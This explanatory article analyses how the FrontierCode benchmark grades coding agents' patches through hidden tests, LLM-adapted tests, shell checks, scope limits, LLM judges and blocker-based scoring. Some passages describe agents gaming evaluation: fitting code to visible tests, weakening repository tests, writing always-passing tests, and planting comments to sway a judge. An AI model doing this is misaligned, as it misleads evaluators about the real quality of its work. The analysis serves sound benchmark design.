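Lu and colleagues call the 36 repositories "flagship" projects. They include Celery, which runs background jobs for Python programs, and the team-chat program Mattermost. Each has more than 28,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Projects like these are a sensible place to study code review because they need clear standards for patches from strangers, and their maintainers have years of practice applying them.

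Much professional programming differs from open-source work. A company's code may depend on internal systems that outsiders have never seen, and its conventions may be unwritten and known only to employees. A reviewer there might accept an untidy fix to meet a deadline, or reject well-written code for a business reason that wouldn't apply to an open-source project. Projects with one developer may have no review.

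Models' training data also probably includes much of the code in these famous repositories, along with years of public discussion about it. Familiarity with the code may be one reason GPT-5 did much worse on SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks than on its public ones. Agents could therefore do better on FrontierCode than they would on an unfamiliar codebase, even though Cognition keeps the tasks private. A version of the answer may also be public when a task comes from a chain of merged pull requests. DeepSWE avoids this problem because its solutions were never submitted to the projects.

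A little over 20 maintainers covered the 36 repositories, so the standard for a given project may often come from one person. That makes it hard to separate the project's standards from one reviewer's taste, as with pytest and Sphinx in METR's study.

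## How a submitted patch is checked

When an agent finishes a FrontierCode task, the grading software checks its patch against the maintainer's rubric, one criterion at a time. Lu and colleagues group the criteria under six qualities and use different kinds of checks for them.

| Quality | Question | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a language model first adapts in complex tasks |
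| Regression safety | Does it leave the rest of the program working? | A shell command |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does the code build and pass the project's lint and style checks? | A shell command |
| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the behaviour the task asks for? | A run of those tests on the original code |
| Scope | Does the patch touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files, size and location |
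| Code quality | Does the code follow the project's conventions, use sound design and stay readable? | A language model's review |

SWE-bench's tests cover only the checks in the first two rows. The calendar patch, with its duplicated title function and forty reordered lines, could pass the checks in the first four rows and still fail those in the last two.

### Injected tests

FrontierCode's basic check of behaviour is a set of ordinary hidden tests. The grader copies the test files into the repository, runs them and then removes them. All of these tests must pass.

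Agents must not see these tests while they work. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that language models that could see a programming task's tests consistently adapted their code to fit the tests, even when told not to use them. In extreme cases, the solution contained pieces of the tests. An agent that could read the calendar program's test might handle the one event in it and leave similar events broken.

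### Adapting the tests to the patch

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes tests like these as limited by their coverage and by their sensitivity to superficial variations in code. SWE-Bench Pro handles those variations by giving the agent the names the tests expect. FrontierCode lets the agent choose the names, then adjusts the tests or the program so that the two match.

Lu and colleagues grade complex tasks with a method they call adaptive classical grading. Their tool, mutagent, uses a language model to make small edits to the test environment or the application code so that the two fit together. The grader then runs the adapted tests as usual, and they must pass.

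Suppose the calendar's maintainer asks for a function that supplies the title for exported files, but doesn't say what to call it. The program stores `None` if the user never typed a title and an empty string, `""`, if the user deleted it. The reference solution calls the function `export_title`, and the hidden test covers both cases:

```python
def test_missing_titles():
    assert export_title(Event(title=None)) == "(untitled)"
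    assert export_title(Event(title="")) == "(untitled)"
```

An agent writes a correct function but names it `title_for_export`. Without adaptation, the test stops with an error because `export_title` doesn't exist. mutagent could change the name in both lines of the test, which would then pass. The patch still has to handle both kinds of missing title, so the test is as strict as before.

A second agent also picks the name `title_for_export`, but its function takes only the title instead of the whole event. It also has a bug:

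```python
def title_for_export(title):
    if title is None:
        return "(untitled)"
    return title
```

If the user deleted the title, this function returns the empty string and the exported file has a blank where the title should be. Changing the name in the test is no longer enough, because the test supplies an event and the function needs a title. The language model might connect them with a short bridging function:

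```python
def export_title(event):
    return title_for_export(event.title)
```

With this bridge the second assertion fails, as it should. But the model might write the last line slightly differently:

```python
    return title_for_export(event.title or None)
```

In Python, `event.title or None` turns an empty string into `None`, so the bridge corrects the deleted title before the agent's function receives it. Both assertions pass and the grader accepts the patch. The real program doesn't use the bridge, so users who deleted a title still get a blank.

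Wording can cause a similar mistake. mutagent is supposed to allow differences in error messages, which usually don't matter. But every other screen in the calendar program shows "(untitled)", so the exact text is part of the correct behaviour. If an agent's function returned "No title", the model might treat that as another harmless difference and edit the test to match.

*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that language models made a related mistake when writing tests. When a test failed or didn't compile, they sometimes added new classes meant to override existing parts of the program. Depending on the technique, about 4% to 6% of the generated files contained extra classes or interfaces. Those models were writing tests from scratch, so the figures don't measure mutagent's error rate, but they make the bridging mistake plausible,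 since a test that runs against a replacement class no longer checks the original code.

Once the tests have been adapted, they are deterministic, as Lu and colleagues say: the same code always gets the same result. But the language model could make different adaptations for the same patch on another occasion, which could change the result. Cognition could reduce this risk by letting the model change only names, not expected values or inputs, but the grader would then reject more of the unusual solutions that mutagent is meant to accommodate.

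### Shell commands

FrontierCode's command checks run a command in the repository. The command might run the project's existing tests, compile the code or start a linter. The check passes if the command's exit code, the number it returns when it finishes, is 0. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure.

Whoever writes the rubric has to choose the command carefully. The guidelines for the jsonschema task, for example, tell the agent to run `make configure compile`, which compiles the program and formats the code in place. If a grader ran only that command, a badly formatted patch could pass, because the command would fix the formatting and then report success. The guidelines also tell the agent to check that running `make` leaves no further code changes. A grader could do the same by committing the patch, running the formatter and running `git diff --exit-code`, which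 returns 1 if any file has changed.

Exit codes can also mislead by accident. In the Bash shell, `make test | tee log.txt` runs the tests and uses `tee` to save a copy of their output. By default, the exit code comes from `tee`, so the command can return 0 even when the tests fail.

An agent can also make the command succeed by deleting or weakening a test that its patch breaks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that grades expert-written tasks with rubrics, gives editing a repository's own tests as an example of behaviour that test-only grading rewards. A grader can prevent this by restoring the original tests before running the command, or by forbidding changes to those files.

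A good patch can fail if a test was already broken before the agent started. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 engineering tasks from the data company Surge AI, allows for this by flagging failures known to predate the agent's change. A language model then uses the test results as evidence to decide whether the patch meets each criterion. This lets the grader disregard a faulty test, but it makes every verdict depend on the model's judgment. FrontierCode's command checks involve no such judgment, so the commands themselves have to be right.

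### Testing the agent's own tests

An agent can technically meet a project's requirement for tests by writing one that always passes, such as `assert True`. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, calls this an "always-green no-op test".

FrontierCode looks for such tests with what Lu and colleagues call a reverse-classical check. The grader runs the agent's tests on the repository at its base commit, before any fix, and the criterion passes if the tests fail. A test that exports an untitled calendar event meets the criterion because the export crashes on the old code. `assert True` doesn't meet it because it passes on the old code.

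Agents write tests that would fail this check, and projects merge them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for performance problems, found that the tests in most merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Only about one fix in nine included a test of the performance property.

Some of those tests may still have been useful. If an agent makes a function faster, or refactors it by reorganizing the code without changing what it does, a test that the function still returns the right answers should pass on both the old and new versions. A reverse-classical check therefore suits bug fixes and new features better than it suits speed improvements or refactoring.

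Failing on the old code doesn't make a test good, either. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) describes an evaluation that ran the same tests on a build containing a known bug and on a build without it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Build with the bug | Build without the bug | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the bug |
| Fails | Fails | The test is broken, or it found a defect present in both builds |
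| Passes | Fails | The test may treat the buggy behaviour as correct |
| Passes | Passes | The test misses the bug, or checks something the bug doesn't affect |

The first two rows give the same result if the test is run only on the old code. If the agent misspells the name of a file that its test needs, the test will fail on every version of the program and still meet the criterion. Catching this requires running the test on the patched code too. FrontierCode can do that with a shell command if the command includes the agent's new tests. SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce bugs, uses the results of both runs. *AssertFlip* (2025) reports its SWT-Bench results as a fail-to-pass rate, the share of attempts whose tests fail before the fix and pass after it.

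The check is especially easy to satisfy when a task adds a new function. A C++ test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` won't compile on the original jsonschema code, because the function doesn't exist there. That counts as a failure even if the test doesn't verify what the function prints.

A test can even fail before the fix, pass after it and still check very little:

```python
def test_export_untitled():
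    export(Event(title=None))
```

This test crashes on the old calendar code and passes on the fixed code. But it doesn't check the exported file, so it would also pass if the export left the title blank.

Mutation testing is a stricter check. In *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, harryfloyd explains that a tool makes one small change to working code, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and runs all the tests. If every test still passes, the tests would miss that bug. The tool then restores the code and tries another change. In the calendar program, it could change "(untitled)" to an empty string, and the test above would still pass, revealing its weakness. Mutation testing runs all the tests again for every change, so it takes far more computing time than one run on the old code.

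It would also be closer to what Cognition wants from agents. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announces a later version of the benchmark, asks for "nontrivial tests that actually catch bugs". The reverse-classical check rules out many trivial tests, but it runs the agent's tests on only one broken version of the code.

### Limits on scope

Scope checks look at how much of the project a patch changes, and where. Lu and colleagues combine three types of limit:

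- File rules say which files a patch may change, may not change or must delete.
- Size limits cap the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files modified.
- Semantic limits use a language model to check the nature or location of a change, for example whether it stays inside one function.

The 40 reordered lines in the calendar patch show why one limit may not be enough. A diff usually shows a moved line as one deletion and one addition, so moving 40 lines can produce 80 changed lines but no net growth. A cap of 30 changed lines would reject the patch, but a cap of 30 lines of net growth wouldn't. Rules about which files the agent may edit wouldn't help if it reordered lines in the export file, which it has to edit anyway. The duplicated title function might add only five lines to that file, so it could pass all these limits.

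Scope checks are better at catching work that nobody needed. In one sudo L7 task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organizations. The app already had one. Heiner and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 came across the relevant code but built a second system, with a new interface and database structure. All 267 of its tests passed. A size limit could have rejected the patch without anyone having to understand the feature. The best response was to point out the existing feature and ask what the user needed. FrontierCode grades only the patch, so it couldn't have rewarded that response.

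Good patches can fail if the limits are too tight. To reuse `display_title`, an agent might first have to move it to a file that both the screens and the export code can use. That takes more edits than copying the logic, but the result is easier to maintain. A careful agent may also write longer tests than those in the reference solution. Because the agent never sees the limits, the rubric's author has to set them loosely enough to allow such patches. This became harder in FrontierCode 2.0, which puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code.

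### Language models as judges

A language model checks code quality by scoring the agent's diff against a plain-English instruction, and the criterion passes if the score reaches a set threshold. Lu and colleagues prefer tests for anything a test can settle and use language models for softer qualities, such as whether code is readable or idiomatic (written the way experienced programmers in that language would write it). At launch, swyx, the outside contributor, estimated that language models judge roughly 60% of the benchmark's 3,000 or so criteria.

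A specific instruction is much easier for the judge to apply. The calendar's maintainer could write, "The export code should get the title from `display_title` and not build its own text." The judge then only has to look for one function call. If the instruction only asks whether the patch follows the project's conventions, the judge has to work out what those are, and a diff contains little of the surrounding code. The agent didn't change the part of the program that contains `display_title`, so the diff may not show the duplication.

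*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) tested a related kind of judge, a model that marks each statement in a rubric as satisfied or not, and found that its scores were consistent when it applied the same rubric repeatedly. But a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time, so its verdicts need to be compared with people's.

Heiner and colleagues made such a comparison for sudo L7. Three candidate graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85% or 86% of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. Those figures may be too high, because whenever the three models were unanimous, the engineers saw the models' verdict before confirming or overturning it. The sudo L7 graders can also run the code and read a record of the agent's whole session, whereas FrontierCode's judge reviews the diff. The results make it plausible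 that a language model can apply a maintainer's criteria about as well as another engineer, but they don't measure Cognition's judge. Lu and colleagues don't say which model they use or what its threshold is.

Heiner and colleagues cite earlier research that found that language models used as judges can favour longer answers and their own output. The second bias could distort FrontierCode's rankings if the judge comes from the same company as one of the agents. The judge also reads some text written by the agent, so a code comment claiming that a function follows the project's conventions might influence the verdict without improving the code.

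### The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker

In the jsonschema task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed the right output and still got a zero. C++ programs print by sending text to a stream with the `<<` operator, and `std::cerr` is the stream for standard error. The new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, has to print the prefix and return a stream to which the rest of the program can send the message. A simple version would be:

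```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  std::cerr << "warning: ";
  return std::cerr;
}
```

Some of jsonschema's warnings run over several lines. The rubric requires the whole message to go through the function in a single statement, like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n"
              << "Third line\n";
```

Opus 4.8 wrote this instead:

```cpp
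LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
std::cerr << "Third line\n";
```

Opus's version and the single statement both print "warning:" once, followed by the three lines. Opus was right not to call `LOG_WARNING()` separately for each line, because that would have printed the prefix three times.

Both versions compile, and a test that compares the program's output can't distinguish them. Lu and colleagues don't say which kind of check enforces the blocker. It is probably a language model's review, since the criterion asks for idiomatic use of the function. A test could also enforce it by temporarily replacing `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to a different stream and checking that all three lines arrive there.

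Lu and colleagues explain the maintainer's criterion without quoting the maintainer. Andrew He, a Cognition engineer, reviewed the models' work on the task. The objection to Opus's patch is that its later lines assume `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream, and a future change to the function could make that untrue.

Two such changes would be redirecting warnings to a file and adding a `--quiet` option that hides them. A programmer could add the option by having `LOG_WARNING()` return a stream that discards its text. With Opus's version, the second and third lines would still print, and the programmer would have to search the code for the leftover `std::cerr` lines.

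There is a fairly good case for calling this a matter of taste. According to the task description, warnings always go to standard error and print whether or not the user asks for detailed output, so Opus relied on behaviour that the maintainer had specified. Nobody has asked for a `--quiet` option, and programmers often advise against writing code for changes that may never come. If the original code printed each line with its own `std::cerr` statement, as Opus's version suggests, changing only the first one also keeps the diff small.

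But the task was to route all warnings through the function, and two-thirds of the message in this example bypasses it. The maintainer's approach would have taken no extra lines. The criterion therefore guards against a real maintenance burden, even if that burden is small and may never arise.

Agents have made a more serious mistake of this kind in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In *benchmarking ai agent retrieval strategies on kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a bug whose correct fix passed an error on to the calling code, which would then tolerate that specific case. Every agent instead suppressed the error where it arose, a result CNCF calls "functionally similar, but architecturally wrong". Suppressing the error deprives the calling code of information it could use as soon as the patch is merged,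 whereas Opus's patch loses nothing until somebody changes `LOG_WARNING()`.

Making the criterion a blocker is harder to defend than including it in the rubric. Many maintainers would ask for the change, but some would merge the patch and tidy up the three lines themselves. If the criterion had not been a blocker, Opus would have lost only part of its score.

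## How the checks become a pass rate and a score

Opus 4.8's `LOG_WARNING()` patch got zero because FrontierCode gives no credit to a patch that fails certain criteria, called blockers. The maintainer who writes a rubric marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight relative to the others.

A blocker is a requirement that code must meet to be merged. Lu and colleagues class correctness checks as blockers, along with some other concerns such as performance and limits on scope. Non-blockers are signs of quality that a reviewer might comment on without holding up the merge, such as code style, readability and type safety (using each kind of value only where the program expects it). Maintainers can depart from this division, as jsonschema's did when they made the stylistic `LOG_WARNING()` criterion a blocker.

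### Scoring one attempt

An attempt passes if its patch meets every blocker, however many non-blockers it misses. Its score follows from two rules:

- If the patch fails any blocker, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria in the rubric.

Lu and colleagues call the score a "weighted aggregate" and don't write out the division, but division is the natural reading because a patch that meets every item then scores 100%. They count all the rubric items that a passing patch meets, so blockers seem to carry weight too. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 also gives a zero to attempts flagged for unfair use of the internet.

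Suppose the calendar program's maintainer writes this rubric for the export bug, with weights that add up to 10:

| Criterion | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every event without a title exports as "(untitled)" | Blocker | 3 |
| The export code gets that text from `display_title` | Blocker | 2 |
| The agent's test checks the text in the exported file | Non-blocker | 3 |
| New code has type hints | Non-blocker | 1 |
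| New names are clear | Non-blocker | 1 |

An agent then tries the task five times:

| Attempt | What the patch gets wrong | Weight met | Passes? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10 | Yes | 100% |
| 2 | Its test runs the export but never looks at the file | 7 | Yes | 70% |
| 3 | It writes the title logic again instead of calling `display_title` | 8 | No | 0% |
| 4 | It leaves out the type hints | 9 | Yes | 90% |
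| 5 | It calls `display_title` only for titles the user never typed, so deleted titles export as blanks | 7 | No | 0% |

Three of the five attempts pass, so the pass rate is 60%. The score is the average of the last column, (100 + 70 + 0 + 90 + 0) / 5, or 52%.

Attempts 2 and 5 show why the benchmark needs blockers. Both patches meet criteria worth 7 out of 10 points, but attempt 2 fixes the bug and has a weak test, while attempt 5 still exports blanks. A plain weighted average would rate the two patches equally and give the agent 82% overall, even though two of its five patches were unfit to merge.

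### Averaging over attempts and tasks

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each reasoning effort the model offers. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it acts. This gives 250 attempts per effort level on Diamond's 50 tasks, 500 on Main and 750 on Extended. Cognition then averages the results at each level. Each attempt's score is a percentage, so a task with forty criteria counts no more than a task with ten.

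Epoch AI labels this kind of average "mean@5". Coding benchmarks often use pass@5 instead, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. The agent in the calendar example would score 100% on pass@5. FrontierCode's average is closer to what a developer can expect from asking once.

The average doesn't show whether a model is erratic or has clear strengths and weaknesses. A model that solves half the tasks perfectly every time and never solves the rest will score 50%, and so will a model that solves every task perfectly on about half its attempts. Results for each task would show the difference. A developer could get much more out of the erratic model by running it several times and keeping the best patch, provided that somebody could tell which patch was best.

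### Why the score is never above the pass rate

A failed attempt counts as 0% in both averages, while a passing attempt counts as 100% in the pass rate and at most 100% in the score. The score therefore can't exceed the pass rate, and the two are equal only if every passing attempt also meets every non-blocker.

Dividing the score by the pass rate gives the average score of the attempts that passed. In the calendar example, 52 / 60 is about 87%, the average of 100, 70 and 90.

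On June 30, 2026, Cognition (2026) published both a pass rate (57.6%) and a score (53.8%) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on the Extended set. If both come from the same effort level, its passing patches scored 93% on average. In that case, Sonnet 5 lost 42.4 points to failed blockers and 3.8 to missed non-blockers in passing patches, which together account for the 46.2 points between its score and a perfect one.

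This model's score was its pass rate with a small deduction. More than nine-tenths of the points it lost came from criteria that maintainers had made blockers.

Sonnet 5's 93% average includes the full weight of the blockers, which a passing patch meets by definition, so the passing patches may have met a smaller share of the non-blockers. If blockers made up half the total weight in every rubric, the patches would have met about 87% of the non-blocking weight. If blockers made up 80%, the patches would have met only about 67%. Lu and colleagues don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how well the model did on style and readability.

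Because a model's pass rate and score are so close, a mislabelled figure is hard to spot. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), which introduced one of Cognition's own coding models, listed the model at 42.3% on version 1.1 of Main in a table headed "Pass rate (%)". Two months later, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) listed it at 42.0%. Other entries in the same row of the *SWE-1.7* table, such as 44.2% for the open-source model Kimi K3, match figures that Cognition later presented as scores. The 42.3% is therefore almost certainly a score too, and the model's pass rate was probably a few points higher. Comparing one model's pass rate with another's score unfairly favours the first model.

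### Near misses and reclassified criteria

A patch that fails even one blocker scores zero, the same as an empty patch. In attempt 3, the agent fixed the calendar bug, wrote a useful test and passed checks worth 8 of the 10 points of weight, but it scored zero because it failed a blocker.

The zero is reasonable if the question is whether a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, but it doesn't measure how much work remains. A maintainer could repair attempt 3 by deleting the new logic and adding one call to `display_title`, while an empty patch would leave all the work to do. If a new model produced near misses on many tasks where an older one produced empty patches, developers would notice the improvement, but the FrontierCode score could stay the same.

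The score can also jump when progress is gradual. A model that meets all but one of a task's blockers still scores zero on that task. Once it meets the last one, its score rises to at least the blockers' share of the weight, which is 50% in the calendar rubric.

A blocker counts for so much that changing whether one criterion is a blocker can reverse a ranking. Agent A is the agent in the calendar example. Agent B makes one perfect attempt and four that duplicate the title logic but are otherwise perfect. The table shows both agents' results if the maintainer keeps the `display_title` criterion as a blocker and if they make it a non-blocker with the same weight.

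| | Agent A: pass rate | Agent A: score | Agent B: pass rate | Agent B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display_title` is a blocker | 60% | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| `display_title` is a non-blocker | 80% | 68% | 100% | 84% |

Neither agent's code has changed. Agent B's patches always work but usually ignore an existing function, while Agent A is better at reusing code but once left part of the bug in place. The maintainer's choice of class determines which fault matters more.

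The real benchmark has many tasks, so a single criterion affects the score less. Still, each task is worth up to 2 points on Diamond, 1 on Main and two-thirds of a point on Extended. If a model failed all five attempts at a Diamond task because of a single blocker, reclassifying that criterion could raise its Diamond score by nearly 2 points, more than the 1.6 points that separated second and third place at launch.

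FrontierCode 2.0 uses the same scoring rule, but its tasks have 43% more blockers. In a table of eight models, Cognition's own SWE-2 is third on version 1.1 and sixth on 2.0. The extra blockers may have caused the drop, but the tasks also changed between the versions. Cognition could isolate the blockers' effect by rescoring the same patches with some blockers turned into non-blockers. If the models stayed in the same order under several reasonable choices of blockers, the ranking would depend less on which checks each maintainer made blockers.

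### Reporting the best effort level

Cognition averages a model's five attempts at each effort setting and reports the highest average. The number of settings varies by model. SWE-2 has three (medium, high and max), and Cognition's figures for Main show that it takes an average of 53 steps per run at medium and 98 at max.

Picking the highest result across effort levels makes the published scores slightly too high on average. Any measured score includes some luck, because a model that tries the same tasks again will pass a few different ones. Suppose a model has two effort levels and its true score is 40% at both, but one batch of runs gives 41% at the first and 39% at the second. Cognition would report 41%, and would do the same if the two results were swapped.

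The more levels a model is tested at, the more likely it is to get a high score at one of them by luck. The next table assumes that a model does equally well at every level and that the random errors in its measured scores are normally distributed, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

| Effort levels tested | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
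| 5 | 1.7 points |

Under these assumptions, a model with five levels would gain about 0.4 points over an equally good model with three.

An error of 1.5 points is plausible for Main. With 500 independent attempts, chance differences between repeated runs can produce a standard error of at most about 2.2 points. The true figure is probably well below that, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and chance has little effect on those results. The overstatement also shrinks if one level is clearly better than the rest, since that level will usually score highest anyway.

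The bias is therefore too small to explain a ten-point lead, but it could matter when two models are nearly tied. Sonnet 5 scored 2 points higher on Extended than the 51.8% Opus 4.8 had scored at launch. Chance could account for a fair part of that gap, even without the choice of effort level. Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) announced that Sonnet 5 had outperformed Opus, but noted that coming adjustments to the benchmark might slightly change the ranking.

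Cognition could remove the bias by choosing each model's best level from one batch of runs and measuring the score at that level with a fresh batch. This would require five more attempts per task at the chosen level. Cognition could also set the level in advance, though one company's "high" may involve far more thinking than another's.

Readers can avoid part of this problem by using Cognition's charts of score against cost. The chart in *GPT-5.6 models are now available in Devin* (2026) plots each effort level as a dot, by score and average cost per attempt. Developers can use it to compare models at a similar price, including at effort levels left out of the headline ranking. Luck still affects these scores, but they weren't selected for being the highest.

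## Grading errors and how Cognition tried to reduce them

Running a model five times on a task averages out random variation in its scores, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the rubric. If a criterion wrongly excludes a certain kind of good patch, it will do so in all five attempts. The maintainers and Cognition's researchers therefore reviewed each task several times for such mistakes.

### Why a rubric is harder to check than a test

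A patch either passes or fails a unit test, so a developer can check the test one patch at a time. The test is too weak if a broken patch passes and too strict if a working patch fails. Lu and colleagues point out that checking one patch at a time is not enough for a rubric, because two patches can both solve the problem and still deserve different scores. The rubric's author has to compare several patches and make sure the better ones score higher.

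Under the calendar rubric, a patch that leaves out the type hints scores 90%, and a patch whose test doesn't check the exported file scores 70%. If the maintainer had swapped the weights of those two criteria, the scores would be reversed. The grader would still be right about which criteria each patch met, and neither score would look odd by itself. Someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the two patches to decide which is better.

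Maintainers can disagree about that too, and one who relies heavily on a type checker might prefer the swapped weights. Lu and colleagues accept that rubric design is subjective. The maintainer also has to think of everything that matters, because an agent loses no points for neglecting a quality that no criterion covers.

### From first draft to final review

The author first writes down the reason for each criterion in the rubric so that later reviewers can challenge it. For example, if the reason for the `LOG_WARNING()` blocker is that the function might change one day, a reviewer can ask whether that justifies a zero.

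The author then writes what Cognition calls a hack report, checking separately for false positives and false negatives. To find false positives, the author imitates a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. To find false negatives, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution and sees whether it fails. Cognition also has its agent, Devin, look for new ways to exploit the rubric.

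For the calendar task, the bad patch might handle titles the user never typed but leave deleted titles blank. If it passes, the hidden test needs another case. The good alternative might move `display_title` to a shared file before calling it. If that patch fails, a size limit is probably too tight. But a looser limit might let through a patch that reorders forty unrelated lines, so the author has to retest the bad patches after each change.

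An author who forgot about deleted titles when writing the rubric may well forget them again when attacking it. Devin can help by trying things the author didn't think of. But Lu and colleagues mention Devin only when discussing exploits, so the protection against false negatives seems to depend mostly on the author's own alternative solution, and an open-ended task can have many more good solutions than one person will write.

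The author then calibrates the rubric by writing four different solutions meant to score at various points from 0 to 100%. The scoring rule makes some scores impossible. On the calendar rubric, for example, no patch can score between 0 and 50%, so the four solutions might score 0, 50, 80 and 100%. Calibration shows whether the rubric ranks the solutions as the author intended, but not whether another maintainer would rank them the same way, because one person wrote both the rubric and the solutions.

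Each contributor belongs to a group with an experienced lead, who then reviews the task with them over several rounds. A Cognition researcher does the final review with the lead and the contributor. Reviewers can send a task back at any stage, and most tasks go through several revisions.

The researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. This seems the best way to find a requirement that the task's author left out of the instructions, provided the researcher hasn't studied the rubric first. Lu and colleagues don't say how large the subset was or how many tasks needed changes afterwards.

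Cognition later said that in 60% of version 1.0 tasks, the finished reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Some of those differences may come from combining several pull requests into one task, so the 60% is not a count of bugs found.

### The 81% claim

Lu and colleagues use the same figure, 81%, for two different claims about the result of this work. They say in one place that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". They define misclassification to include false negatives.

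Cutting false positives by 81% can be very different from cutting all errors by 81%. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 100 bad patches and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. Cutting only the false positives by 81% would leave 19 false positives and 100 false negatives, or about 40% fewer errors in total. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave 38. If all 38 were false positives, false positives would have fallen by only 62%.

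A grader can also reduce false positives just by being stricter, and one that rejected every patch would have none. FrontierCode's blockers make it strict, so a low false positive rate would be much better evidence of accurate grading if the false negative rate were also low.

Lu and colleagues say the 81% comes from an analysis of agent trajectories, or records of agents' attempts at the tasks. They chart both error rates by benchmark, but their text doesn't state the rates, the number of trajectories or who decided which verdicts were wrong. The choice of judge could matter a lot, since METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

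It is also unclear whether the figure covers code quality. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as rewarding a wrong solution and a false negative as penalizing a correct one. If the analysis used those definitions literally, it measured only errors about whether code works and left out the quality criteria, which are the hardest to check.

Readers learn little from a relative reduction, even a well-measured one, unless they know the starting rate. The next table uses invented rates and assumes the new grader accepts every good patch.

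| Old share of bad patches accepted | After an 81% reduction | Bad patches among the passes, if 20% of all patches are good | The same, if 5% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.6% | 23% | 59% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 7% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 1% | 3% |

Each row has the same 81% improvement, but in the top row the new grader could still be wrong about most of the patches it passes. The last column matters more for Diamond, where mergeable patches are probably rare. When nearly all patches are bad, even a small false positive rate can add a lot to the number that pass.

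Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, did publish error rates. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. An 81% reduction from SWE-Bench Pro's 8.5% would put FrontierCode at about 1.6%. If the two companies counted errors the same way, DeepSWE would have fewer false positives than FrontierCode, and Cognition's claim about "other leading benchmarks" would be false for DeepSWE. But they may have counted differently, and Datacurve was assessing its own product.

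Audits of the same benchmark can produce different counts. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers considered weak tests the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks, while its AI agents put the share at 4.1%. OpenAI reported that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, five engineers reviewed each one, and their judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Comparable details from Cognition would make the 81% figure much easier to assess.

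Lu and colleagues call FrontierCode's scores "the most accurate ranking currently available". Fewer errors would help, but a ranking's accuracy also depends on how evenly the errors are spread across models. A grader that wrongly rejects 10% of every model's good patches leaves the models in the right order, but a grader that makes half as many mistakes can misplace a model if they all count against it.

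### How well language models agree with human reviewers

A careful rubric can still produce wrong scores if the language model applying it makes mistakes. Lu and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with maintainers, so the best evidence comes from research on other judges.

The closest study is *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, by Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025). It used patches that an AI agent had written for bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as memory errors. Every patch already made the failing test pass, and the judge had to find the ones that a reviewer should still reject.

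The researchers first tested how consistently people grade patches. Three of them each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and judged the same 52 patches. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.31. When two raters used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

This is good evidence for Cognition's decision to write the standards down. But verdicts also depended on the choice of rubric. When the same person judged the same patches with two different rubrics, the two sets of verdicts had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.35 to 0.49. So if another maintainer had written the rubric for a FrontierCode task, different patches could pass, even with a perfect judge.

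For the main experiment, a language model drafted a rubric for each bug and two developers checked and corrected it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three engineers judged the same patches with the same rubrics, and discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. The reported figures imply these counts:

| | Engineers accepted | Engineers rejected |
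|---|---|---|
| Gemini accepted | 41 | 22 |
| Gemini rejected | 3 | 49 |

Gemini agreed with the engineers on 90 of the 115 patches, or 78%. Given how often each accepted a patch, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Kappa, the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, is (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57.

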